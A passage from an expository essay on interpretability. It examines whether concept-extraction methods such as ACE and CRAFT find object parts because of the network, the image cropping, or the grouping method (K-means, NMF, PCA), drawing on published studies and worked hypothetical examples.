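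For BagNets, the claim that the network works with parts is true by construction. Whether it extends to ordinary networks depends on how similar the two are. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking several well-separated patches of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. If ℓ(*x*) is the class score for image *x*, and δᵢ is the change from masking patch *i*, then a BagNet always satisfies

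ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* + δᵢ)]

as long as the masked patches are further apart than the receptive field is wide. The loss from masking everything together equals the sum of the separate losses, because no patch affects how much another one counts. In a network that responded to a van as a unit, the two sides could differ, since a tyre might count for more with the rest of the van around it.

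VGG-16 came close to behaving like a BagNet. Parts of an image interacted little in VGG-16 when they were more than 30 pixels apart. The network also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on images that a texture-synthesis program had scrambled. But the interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so the kind of classifier that ACE and CRAFT explain resembles a BagNet less.

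### Whether a network encodes which patches belong together

A network might recognise wheels and doors separately and still encode that a particular wheel and door belong to the same van. Recent studies have looked for this information in vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of small square patches and compute an activation for each one. Unlike the crops in CRAFT, the patches exchange information in every layer through a mechanism called attention.

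In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations of two patches whether the patches lay on the same object. The most accurate probe computed *x*ᵀ*My* + *b*, where *x* and *y* are the two activations and the matrix *M* and the number *b* are learned. It was right more often than probes that first assigned each patch to an object or class and then compared the results.

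On photographs with detailed object outlines, always answering "different objects" would have been right 72.6% of the time. Accuracy for the networks in the study depended strongly on how they had been trained:

| Network | Training | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of an image, without labels | 90.2% | 0.78 |
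| ViT-L | ImageNet class labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

So most of these networks contain information about whole objects, and in DINOv2 that information appears to be useful. When Li and colleagues shuffled the relevant component of the activations between patches, a retrained segmentation layer became worse at separating individual objects, and its overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They caution that they haven't established a causal link between this information and performance on other tasks.

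Concept extraction normally uses late layers, but in the network trained on ImageNet labels, the signal was strongest well before the halfway point. Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on a picture of three red cars and a red boat. The middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly represented them as the same thing. A concept list from a late layer could therefore miss a grouping that the network computed in an earlier layer.

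The signal also has a limited range. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe and found that the probability of linking two patches of one object falls with the distance *d* between them, roughly as

*P* = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Here λ sets how quickly the link weakens, *c* is the level at which it settles, and *a* is the size of the drop. The probe correctly linked 97.5% of the pairs for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% for objects covering 64 or more. A dog that fills half of a 224-pixel image covers about 128 of the 256 patches DINOv2 uses at that size, so it belongs to the group with the weakest links. This helps the case for parts, because a network that only loosely connects a dog's nose to its tail may not have much of a whole-dog concept for the cutting to destroy.

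But Singal found no sign that the network separates parts from their objects. In DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, the probe linked a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, to a patch on the mug as often as it linked two patches within the mug. The decay with distance also appeared in CLIP. MAE had almost no signal.

*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) argues that this type of network, a standard vision transformer, never groups its patches into regions and has "no representational commitment to parts". It proposes a modified transformer that does form such groups. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as representing something. Li and colleagues showed that a probe can recover which patches belong together, but this can be true even if no component of the network gathers them into a part or an object.

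Information about parts and whole objects can coexist in the same activations. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* that DINO networks' patch activations for whole pictures of birds group by part, with eyes near eyes and wings near wings. Across 26,459 patches, those closer to a part's boundary were harder to assign to a single part. A patch on a bird's eye can thus resemble other birds' eyes and still be linked to the same bird's wing.

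K-means and NMF would pick up only the resemblance between activations, since they don't use information about which activations come from the same photograph. With ACE and CRAFT, the network also can't compute a link between an eye and a wing in separate pieces. One would therefore expect these methods to produce a dictionary with separate vectors for eyes and wings whether or not the network connects the two.

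### How much the arrangement of parts matters

If a network treats an object as a collection of parts, rearranging the parts should have little effect on its output. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images from 16 broad categories into square tiles and shuffled them. The tiles are about 75 pixels wide in a 3-by-3 grid, close to the size of CRAFT's crops, and about 37 pixels wide in a 6-by-6 grid. Twenty people performed the same task, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

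| | 3-by-3 grid | 6-by-6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% |

With large tiles, every network in the table kept at least 83% of its accuracy. This agrees with ACE's stitching experiment and suggests that pieces about as large as CRAFT's crops contain most of what a network needs to identify a broad category. The drop with smaller tiles shows that the basic ResNet-50, unlike a BagNet, depends on structures that 37-pixel tiles break up. Burgert and colleagues describe this as a reliance on local shape, but they acknowledge that the edges between tiles may also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

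People also kept 97% of their accuracy with the large tiles, even though they have a concept of a whole dog. Shuffling removes the arrangement but leaves the parts, so it can't show whether a network would use the arrangement if the parts weren't enough.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed images that can't be identified from their parts alone. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form different animals or objects depending on their arrangement, such as a wolf in one and an elephant in another. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, the default width of a crop in CRAFT. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

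The researchers tested 86 networks. ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.7% of the pairs, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels in 23.6%, and DINOv2-Base in 61.1%. SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, recognised both in 77.8%, even though its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the label-trained transformer's. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins between neighbouring pieces don't seem to reveal the answer.

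Doshi and colleagues also traced how activations change from layer to layer, comparing pairs of images made from the same pieces with pairs that showed the same kind of object but shared no pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with text, the pairs made from the same pieces had more similar activations in the early layers. The kind of object began to matter after the midpoint, and by the final layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, the pairs made from the same pieces had more similar activations through the last layer.

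This is good evidence for the parts view in ResNet-50, where the parts matter more than the object they form, even in the last layer. The same comparison supports the opposite conclusion for EVA-CLIP. If CRAFT returned eyes and ears from a late layer of that network, its list would omit the information that dominates the layer when the image is complete.

Even ResNet-50 responds to some structure beyond colour and surface texture. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) reduced photographs of objects to black shapes on grey, keeping only the outline and some internal edges. ResNet-50 still named 32.2% of them correctly, compared with 55.4% for DINOv2 and 65.1% for SigLIP2. They then used the shapes as openings in a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through them. Recognition fell to 1.6% for ResNet-50 and 23.1% for SigLIP2, but correct shapes still gave the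 networks more evidence for the right class than scrambled versions did. Vadaei and colleagues don't claim that this isolates an object's overall shape. Some of the correct answers may have come from parts that are still recognisable in black outline, such as wheels.

### From separate parts to a divided object

Units in AlexNet and VGG-16 responded to heads and wheels in complete photographs, so cutting does not invent parts from nothing. ACE's experiments also show that Inception-V3 relies on the concepts ACE finds. It does not follow that the network divides a van into wheels and doors and has no concept of the van itself. A wheel and a door look different, so they almost inevitably produce different activations when each fills the whole input, even in a network with an excellent concept of a van.

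The networks in these studies are also a poor match for the ones CRAFT and ACE analyze. CRAFT's main examples come from a ResNet, but the same-object probes have so far covered only transformers. ACE's main examples come from Inception-V3, and none of the results on binding or arrangement cover that network.

A direct test would change only how the images are cut, keeping the network, layer, grouping method and number of concepts fixed. The anagram results suggest that part-level concepts should survive in much larger crops in ResNet-50, which depends more on the pieces of an image than on their arrangement, while in EVA-CLIP or DINOv2 larger crops should start to produce concepts for whole objects. If large enough crops merged the concepts for the springer's ears and nose into a single dog concept even in ResNet-50, the parts view would have failed in the network that suits it best.

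## The view that the cutting makes the parts

Critics of ACE and CRAFT argue that these methods would return parts of objects whatever the network did with whole ones. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Concept extraction can only group the network's responses to the pieces that enter it.
2. A segmentation algorithm or a fixed grid determines the pieces, without any information from the network.
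3. Most of the pieces are smaller than the object.
4. Therefore, the methods would report part-level concepts even for a network that recognises the object as a whole.

Bianchi and colleagues' 2026 warning about fragmented concepts depends on the second premise. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff had already objected in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) that ACE forms its segments independently of the model, so a segment need not correspond to anything the model distinguishes.

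The third premise probably matters more, since the size of CRAFT's crops keeps the dog out of its dictionary. A program that cut crops of every size at random, from a single eye to nearly the full photograph, would make its cuts without using the network, just as CRAFT does, but some of its crops would contain a whole dog. Another program could base its cuts closely on the network's activations and still produce pieces too small to hold one.

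The first premise needs qualifying for NMF, whose concept vectors don't have to match any single crop. If every crop with a tyre also shows some road, but in varying amounts, NMF may still find separate vectors for tyre and road. But it can't find a response that no crop produced. If one of the layer's numbers is zero for every crop, NMF sets it to zero in every concept vector it uses, because any other value would increase the error. That number is also zero in every k-means centre, since the centres are averages.

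The conclusion combines two claims. The first, that every example picture will show a part, follows from the size of the pieces alone and holds for any network. The second, that the object will be split into several concepts, requires the activations to differ from part to part, which the premises don't guarantee.

### Three hypothetical networks

Three hypothetical networks can illustrate when the second claim holds. In each, the chosen layer has three numbers at every position and is followed by global average pooling. The networks receive photographs of vans without background, in which half the positions show wheels and half show bodywork. Each crop shows only wheels or only bodywork, and we assume for now that it gives the same activation as that area does in the full photograph.

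In the first network, every position on the van gives the same vector, for example (1, 1, 3). Averaging over any crop, or over the full photograph, therefore gives that same vector. Extraction would find one concept, illustrated by a mix of wheels and doors, because every crop would fit it equally well. Inception-V3 cannot work this way, because the concepts ACE found in it were coherent in the intruder task. It must respond differently to different kinds of segment.

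In the second network, wheels give (1, 0, *c*) and bodywork gives (0, 1, *c*), where *c* is a response that all parts of the van share. A full photograph averages to (0.5, 0.5, *c*). Since every photograph gives the same vector, whole images yield one concept while crops yield two. Both results describe the network correctly, because wheels and bodywork produce different activations at their own positions and the averaging hides the difference.

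How different they are depends on *c*. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For wheels and bodywork it is

*c*² / (1 + *c*²)

which gives 0 for *c* = 0, 0.5 for *c* = 1 and 0.9 for *c* = 3. At *c* = 3, the shared response also accounts for 90% of the wheel vector's squared length. Someone who looked at the crops would name this concept "wheel", although most of the vector is a response that any part of the van would produce.

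Whether two such vectors count as one concept then depends on the similarity threshold we choose. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) extracted 70 concepts from Inception-V3 for photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Whenever two concept vectors had a dot product above 0.95, they removed one as a duplicate, which left 53. Under that rule, the wheel and the bodywork would count as separate concepts at *c* = 3 and as one at *c* = 5.

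The result for whole images also depends on wheels filling the same share of every photograph. If they filled a third of some photographs and a tenth of others, the averages would vary, and NMF could separate wheels from bodywork without any cutting. Cutting is needed only to separate things that always appear together in similar proportions. A dog's eyes and nose fit that description better than a van's wheels and doors, because a van looks so different from the front and from the side.

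ACE's three ocean concepts may be a real example of similar vectors. Ghorbani and colleagues list these possible duplicates as a drawback of their method, but the concepts' similar TCAV scores don't show whether the network distinguishes them. In the second hypothetical network, wheels and bodywork would also get equal TCAV scores if the class score depended only on the response they share, however much they differed otherwise.

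It isn't clear that cutting produced the ocean concepts either. A photograph can show both waves and a stretch of water made shiny by sunlight, and superpixels would tend to separate the two by colour. But many photographs probably show only calm or only rough sea, and these could give different activations without being cut.

The third hypothetical network has a whole-van unit, which responds only when wheels and bodywork are both in view. The full photograph gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), but the crops give (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A dictionary built from these crops has no concept that includes the third number. Its closest approximation of the full photograph gives each concept a weight of 0.5, which produces (0.5, 0.5, 0). The missing part, (0, 0, 1), has a length of 1, and the full photograph's activation has a length of about 1.22, so the relative residual is about 0.82. Adding thousands of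 similar crops would not reduce it.

| Hypothetical network | Wheel crop | Bodywork crop | Full photograph | Concepts from crops | Concepts from full photographs | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared response, *c* = 3 | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole-van unit | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |

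Cutting can therefore separate things that always occur together and hide a response to the whole object, but it can't by itself split identical responses. The critics' argument applies best to a network with a whole-van unit, where the list of parts would be accurate but would omit the one response that depends on the whole van. It doesn't apply to the uniform network, although that network arguably also "recognises the object as a whole".

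### How isolation and enlargement change a response

In the example, a crop gives the same activation as that area does within the full photograph. This is unlikely to hold in real networks, especially when the crop is enlarged.

If a van's tyre is 64 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, it covers about four of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's final grid. Each of those positions can use information from the whole tyre and the bodywork around it. CRAFT enlarges a crop of the tyre until it covers all 49 positions. Most positions are then centred on a small piece of rubber or metal, and none can use information from the rest of the van. Details such as the tread are also 3.5 times wider, so they may activate different filters.

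Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, wrote down a condition for the loss of context to make no difference. If *X* is an image, *m* a mask that keeps one part of it and φ the network up to a chosen layer, the condition is

φ(*m* · *X*) = *p*(*m*) · φ(*X*)

where *p*(*m*) is the mask shrunk to the size of the layer's grid. On the left, someone hides everything except the part and then runs the network. On the right, the network processes the full image, and the mask then selects the positions that belong to the part. No useful network can satisfy this for every possible mask, so Stone and colleagues required it only for objects.

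Ordinary networks don't satisfy the condition even then. When the researchers placed a cup near an aeroplane, VGG's activations in the aeroplane's area differed greatly from those for a picture of the aeroplane alone. *A backward pass through a CNN using a generative model* (2016) used a similar set-up, in which a second object moves ten pixels per frame towards an aeroplane until it covers the aeroplane. Stone and colleagues had to add a penalty during training for the difference between the two sides of the equation to get networks closer to the condition. Networks trained with this penalty also recognised objects better.

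This weakens the reassuring result for the uniform network. Suppose its positions all respond alike in a full photograph only because each depends on the whole van. An enlarged tyre and an enlarged door, shown separately, might then produce quite different activations, and extraction would find two concepts even though the full photograph produces the same response at every position. The cutting would have replaced identical responses with different ones, though it still wouldn't have split them.

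Missing context can also have less effect than expected, because a network may fill it in. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) suggests that vision networks can encode a concept from its surroundings after its pixels have been removed. If a tyre alone can activate the whole-van unit in this way, the crops in the third network would give (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), as in the second network with *c* = 1. The response to the van would then be in the dictionary, but spread across the "wheel" and "bodywork" vectors, where nobody looking at the crops would notice it.

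Defenders of cropping reply that networks learn from crops anyway. Fel and colleagues relied on this when they chose crops over superpixels, and Kondapaneni and colleagues say that their patches lie within the domain of the training images because all the networks they compared had been trained with cropping. This is a good reason to expect networks to respond sensibly to enlarged crops. But a common recipe for training ImageNet classifiers takes crops that cover between 8% and 100% of the image, and CRAFT's 64-pixel crops cover only 8.2%. If the areas of the training crops are spread evenly over that range, only about one in 500 is that small.

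Training on crops rewards the network for predicting "springer" whether an ear appears alone or on a dog. This doesn't make the ear's activations the same in both cases, but it could bring them closer together in the last layers. If they became close enough, ears and noses would merge into one concept even with small crops. CRAFT finds separate concepts for the springer, which suggests that this hasn't fully happened in the layer it uses.

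Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested the effect of enlargement with ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. Their method, HU-MCD, gets segments from a segmentation network and avoids both grey filling and enlargement. It sends a mask through ResNet-50 along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. For comparison, they filled the area around each segment with grey, either leaving the segment at its original size or cropping and enlarging it as ACE does. They then removed or added concepts in order of importance and measured ResNet-50's accuracy.

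The mask produced the most faithful importance scores. Grobrügge and colleagues report in their supplement that the two versions with grey performed about equally well, and they conclude that scale and proportions play a significant role. They seem to reason that an enlarged segment should have done better than a small one at its original size, because it comes with far less grey, and that the distortion from enlargement must have cancelled out this advantage. That is possible, but the same result would appear if neither the amount of grey nor the enlargement mattered much. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the scale while keeping the amount of grey constant.

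### Measuring what a dictionary of crops leaves out

The residual offers a way to test real networks for responses that the cutting has hidden. One would build a dictionary from crops, use it to reconstruct the activations of uncut photographs, and measure how much is missing. With *g*(*x*) for the pooled activation of a photograph and **W** for the dictionary, the relative residual is

*r*(*x*) = min over *u* ≥ 0 of ‖*g*(*x*) − *u***W**ᵀ‖ / ‖*g*(*x*)‖

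The residual lies between 0, for a perfect reconstruction, and 1, for a photograph the dictionary can't describe at all. CRAFT already solves this minimisation whenever it describes an uncut image, so the test would need almost no extra computation. In the earlier example of a van whose outline no crop could show, the residual is 0.54, which is lower than 0.82 because the tyre and logo vectors could account for some of the response to the outline.

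When a photograph is divided into equal tiles, its residual can exceed the average residual of the cropped tiles only if the network responds differently to the tiles in place than to the tiles alone. The photograph's pooled activation is the average of the activations over its tiles. If each tile gave the same activation on its own, the photograph's activation would be the average of the crops' activations. NMF can describe that average by averaging the crops' weights, so the photograph's residual could be no larger than the crops' average residual.

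The test would need two controls. A dictionary of 10 or 25 vectors can't reconstruct even the crops perfectly, so one would first measure the error for new crops from the same class. The second control would separate the effect of the object's arrangement from the effects of enlargement. One could shuffle each photograph's tiles without enlarging them, then reconstruct the shuffled image from the same dictionary. Enlargement would affect the shuffled and original images about equally, but only the original contains a correctly assembled van. If the original's residual were clearly higher, the dictionary would probably be missing a response to the assembled van. The comparison would be imperfect because shuffling also adds edges between the tiles.

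Collecting the leftovers from many photographs would also help. If they mostly pointed in one direction, that direction might represent a whole-object concept, and researchers could look for the images that activate it most. If they pointed in all directions, they would more likely reflect the peculiarities of each photograph.

Based on the anagram experiments of Doshi and colleagues, crops should leave out relatively little in ResNet-50 and more in the late layers of EVA-CLIP.

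But the test can't detect every effect of cutting. The second hypothetical network has a residual of zero, although crops divide its van in two and full photographs don't. Detecting this kind of split requires comparing the concepts from pieces of different sizes.

### Related measurements

Several researchers have measured how much a set of concepts leaves out, but mostly by looking at the network's answers. Yeh and colleagues call a set of concepts complete if the concept scores are enough to recover the network's predictions. They train a small network to convert the scores back into activations, pass these through the remaining layers, and calculate

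completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on 50 classes, where guessing is right 2% of the time. Concepts that allow 80% accuracy would have a completeness of (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89.

Yeh and colleagues show why measuring the completeness of a set of concepts can reveal more than scoring each concept separately. If a model's answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features is present, and each feature is present half the time, knowing all but one of the features is no better than guessing, so that set has a completeness of zero. TCAV could miss such features because it assumes that moving towards a concept has a consistent effect on the class score.

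Yeh and colleagues also tested ACE on artificial images in which five of 15 shapes determined the labels. Participants identified an average of 3 of the five shapes from ACE's concepts when the pieces were patches, and 2.75 when they were superpixels. They identified all five from the concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' own method. ACE can therefore miss concepts known to determine the labels. But each shape was a simple object, so the experiment doesn't show whether ACE would divide a more complicated one.

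Completeness has a serious weakness as a test for hidden wholes. In the network with a whole-van unit, the weights for wheels and bodywork determine whether the unit responds. The small network could learn this rule and recover every prediction, so the dictionary of parts would be fully complete despite its residual of 0.82. The more recent definition by Kůr and colleagues has the same limitation. It uses the smallest average error with which any allowed function can recover the network's outputs from the concepts, and for this dictionary that error could be zero.

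Vielhaben and colleagues' measure is closer to the residual test, because it looks for directions that the concepts don't cover. In their method, a concept can be a plane or a space with more dimensions instead of a single direction. Whatever lies at right angles to all the concepts goes into a remainder, called the orthogonal complement. If *w* is the list of weights with which the last layer computes a class score, and *w*⊥ is the portion of *w* in the remainder, then

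η = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²

is the share of the weights that the concepts cover.

HU-MCD uses the same measure but builds its concepts from segments. It uses the segmentation network's finest division of each image and keeps segments that cover at least 1% of the image, so many of them should be parts. According to the supplement, the concepts for the ten classes covered from 65% of the squared weights (airliner) to 79% (police van), with 67% for the golden retriever. Roughly a fifth to a third of what determines each class score therefore lies outside the concepts.

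The remainder may belong partly to whole objects, but it could contain backgrounds, rare parts and evidence against the class as well. The score η also partly reflects the number of concepts. HU-MCD found 20 clusters for the police van and 11 for the airliner, and across the ten classes the correlation between the number of clusters and η is about 0.8.

The class weights and the activations can also lead to different conclusions. In the network with a whole-van unit, the concepts for wheels and bodywork cover two thirds of the squared class weights if the class score is the sum of all three numbers, and all of them if the score excludes the third number. The residual for the full photograph is 0.82 in both cases, because the unit responds whether or not the last layer uses it. An unused response matters less for explaining the network's answer, but it is still relevant to whether the network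 represents the van as a whole.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues tested faithfulness directly on activations by removing or adding concepts in the reconstruction **UW**ᵀ and measuring how the class score changed. The reconstruction contains only what the dictionary can describe, so any response to the whole object that the dictionary lacks is absent throughout the test. A steep curve shows that the concepts are ranked correctly by importance, but it doesn't measure how much the dictionary left out.

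In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues studied how models that process images and text recognise artistic styles. They cut each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and extracted concepts from the patches with a variant of NMF, then repeated the process with the uncut pictures and fewer concepts. One print that the model assigned to the Northern Renaissance belonged to an image-level concept that captured only a general motif. The patch-level concepts were more specific, such as dense crosshatching and landscapes with hybrid creatures.

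The critics would expect this pattern, with general concepts coming from whole pictures and local ones from pieces of the same pictures. But the researchers also asked for fewer concepts from the whole pictures, which alone could make those concepts more general. Artistic style, unlike an object, is also spread across the picture and has no obvious boundary.

The study doesn't provide a residual either. Limpijankit and colleagues had difficulty connecting the two sets of concepts because the activations of simple patches and complete artworks are distributed differently. They counted which patch concepts were unusually common in pictures with a given image concept, rather than reconstructing one set from the other. If crosshatching appeared in 60% of those pictures and 15% of all pictures, for instance, it would be four times as common as expected. This shows which details accompany a motif,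 but not whether the model's response to the motif amounts to more than its responses to the details.

The patch concepts were not merely products of the cutting, since the model used the same details in whole pictures. The researchers tested this by blurring parts of uncut pictures, either the four patches most strongly associated with the correct style or four random patches. Blurring the associated patches lowered the model's probability for the correct style more than blurring random ones in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all of them.

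## The view that the grouping method makes the parts

Two researchers can pass the same crops through the same network and get different concepts if they use different grouping methods or ask for different numbers of concepts. Some of the fragmentation may therefore come from the grouping step rather than from the cutting or the network.

### One problem, three constraints

Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that K-means, NMF and PCA (principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data with a few directions) all look for

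**A** ≈ **UV**ᵀ

Here **V** holds the concept vectors, written **W** in CRAFT. K-means assigns each piece to a single concept, and NMF rules out negative numbers. PCA allows them, but it requires **V**ᵀ**V** = **I**, so its concept vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, one responding to ears and the other to noses. Four uncut photographs of dogs give (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the user asks each method for two concepts.

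| Method | Concept vectors | A possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.5) | A dog with prominent ears; a dog with a prominent nose |
| PCA | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | A dog; more ear than nose |
| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1), among other solutions | An ear; a nose |

Every row uses the same network and the same uncut photographs, so only the grouping method differs. K-means averages whole dogs, so its centres are whole dogs. PCA finds one vector for the dog and another for the contrast between ears and nose. Only NMF can return the ear and the nose separately.

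PCA can also lose the whole, because PCA programs usually subtract the average activation first. In this example, the two responses add up to 5 in every photograph, so only the contrast between them would remain. Fel and colleagues warn of the same problem, noting that PCA might overlook the dog's head if every example of the class shows one.

How well the methods fit the data doesn't settle which description is better. For ten ImageNet classes in ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. No method can have a lower error than PCA with the same number of vectors, but NMF came so close that the fit gives little reason to prefer PCA's description.

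### Why NMF favours parts

Fel and colleagues write that NMF "inherently fosters a parts-based representation", because it can only add vectors together. Suppose a dictionary contains a vector for a dog's whole face, and a photograph shows a dog whose ears are hidden under a hat. PCA can use the face vector and subtract the ears. NMF can't subtract them, so using the face vector would add ears that the activation lacks. With separate vectors for the ears and nose, NMF can represent both this photograph and ones where the ears are visible.

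Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, trace the idea to Lee and Seung, who proposed non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) in 1999 as a way to find the parts of objects. Lee and Seung applied three methods to 2,429 small photographs of faces, using 49 vectors for each method. A version of K-means and PCA both returned whole faces, though some of PCA's looked distorted. NMF returned mouths, noses and other local features. All three methods received the same uncut photographs, so the results differed only because of the methods' constraints.

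This result helps to explain CRAFT's concepts but not ACE's. ACE uses K-means, which has no bias towards parts and returned whole faces when given whole faces. If ACE's clusters show tyres and car windows, this is because the segments already showed them and the network responded differently to each.

The explanation is incomplete even for CRAFT, because NMF's constraint can explain why a springer has several concepts but not why they are its eyes, nose and ears. In NMF, a part is a set of numbers that rise and fall together. In Lee and Seung's experiment those numbers were pixels, so a part was an area of the face. CRAFT applies NMF to pooled activations, which contain no positions, so a set of responses that rise together might equally stand for an ear, brown fur or grass.

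The division also seems less clean in the weights than in the pictures. Fel and colleagues report that 95% of the weights in K-means were zero. Since K-means assigns each input to one concept, this means that they asked for about 20 concepts. For NMF in ResNet-50, 44% of the weights were zero, so an average input used about 11 of the 20 concepts. Many of those weights may be tiny. Still, a reader who sees only the crops with the largest weights on "ear" won't notice how many other concepts were used to describe them.

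### When NMF finds the true parts

The table of dog concepts shows only one of NMF's solutions. The vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4) also reconstruct all four photographs perfectly. For instance, (3, 2) is two thirds of (4, 1) plus one third of (1, 4). The user could therefore get either an ear and a nose or two kinds of whole dog from the same method with the same number of concepts.

Donoho and Stodden explain this ambiguity geometrically. The non-negative weighted sums of a set of concept vectors form a cone. NMF has to find a cone that contains every data point and stays within the region where no coordinate is negative. If every number in the data is above zero, there is space between the data and the edge of that region, so many cones fit.

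They proved that only one solution exists, apart from the order and scale of the vectors, when the data meet three conditions:

1. Every image is a sum of parts with non-negative weights.
2. Each part, in each of its positions, has at least one pixel that nothing else in the images activates.
3. The images include every combination of parts and positions.

A test of the theory used drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, for a total of 256 drawings. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. But the torso appeared in every drawing, which violates the theory's conditions, and faint copies of it ended up in several of the limb vectors.

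Photographs of springers are much further from meeting the third condition, since few show a nose without the rest of the head. Crops supply the missing examples. If we add an ear crop that gives (5, 0) and a nose crop that gives (0, 5) to the four photographs, the cone has to reach both axes. The two whole-dog vectors no longer fit, and the only solution left is one vector for the ear and one for the nose.

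The same reasoning applies to more than two parts. For each of *r* parts, the proof requires *r* − 1 linearly independent examples that lack that part. One pure crop of each part is enough, because the crops of the other *r* − 1 parts all lack the part in question. For the stick figure, 16 cut-out limbs could replace 256 drawings.

Crops don't guarantee the second condition, which in a network would require some number in the layer to respond only to ears. Suppose the ear crop gives (5, 1) because the nose detector also responds weakly to ears. NMF could then choose any ear vector between (1, 0) and (5, 1). This range is still narrower than the one the photographs allow, which extends to (4, 1).

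Cutting and grouping therefore reinforce each other. NMF can describe a set of dogs through their parts, and crops rule out many alternative descriptions. But Donoho and Stodden call a solution correct when it recovers the components the data were made from. If the data are crops of ears and noses, "ear" and "nose" are correct by this definition, even for a network with a unit that responds only to whole dogs.

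The torso's likely counterpart in CRAFT is any response shared by all of a class's crops, like the one that wheels and bodywork share in the earlier example.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge in the CRAFT paper that their solutions may not be unique, but they found little variation between runs. The crops may have narrowed the range of possible solutions, as we would expect if this argument is right. But their program also starts from a solution that a standard routine calculates from the activations, so the runs may be similar because they start in nearly the same place.

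### The number of concepts

The user also chooses the number of concepts, such as the 25 per class that Ghorbani and colleagues requested or the 10 or 20 in Xplique's version of CRAFT.

In a simple example, a layer represents each of six crops with three numbers, which respond to ear shape, nose shape and white fur. Two brown ears each give (4, 0, 0), two white ears each give (4, 0, 2) and two noses each give (0, 4, 1). K-means returns the following centres.

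| K | Centres | Total squared distance to the centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.7, 1.3, 1) | 46.7 |
| 2 | (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (4, 0, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 1) | 0 |

When K, the number of concepts, is 1, ears and noses merge into a concept that a viewer might call a dog's head. With K = 2 they separate, and with K = 3 the ears split into brown and white. The error falls steeply from one concept to two but only slightly from two to three, which suggests that the main division in these activations is between ears and noses. A user who sets K to 25 in advance never sees this pattern. ACE's three ocean concepts could be the same kind of split as the brown and white ears.

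With NMF, asking for more concepts can replace the earlier ones entirely. If the user asks for one concept from the four dog photographs, NMF returns a vector in the direction (1, 1), the whole dog. If the user asks for two, it can return (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. PCA would keep (1, 1) and add the contrast. Bianchi and colleagues criticise this behaviour of NMF, and they choose the number of concepts automatically and merge similar ones.

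Asking for too many concepts does less damage than asking for too few. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* counts a concept as recoverable from a dictionary if it equals a non-negative combination of the dictionary's vectors. Averaging "brown ear" and "white ear" gives (4, 0, 1), the general ear. Two thirds of the general ear plus one third of the nose gives the single centre from K = 1, but no multiple of that centre gives an ear or a nose.

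This can distinguish some kinds of fragmentation. If an object is split only because the user asked for many concepts, its vector still lies within the cone and the user can reassemble it from the pieces. The user can't recover a response that the crops never activated.

### Very large dictionaries

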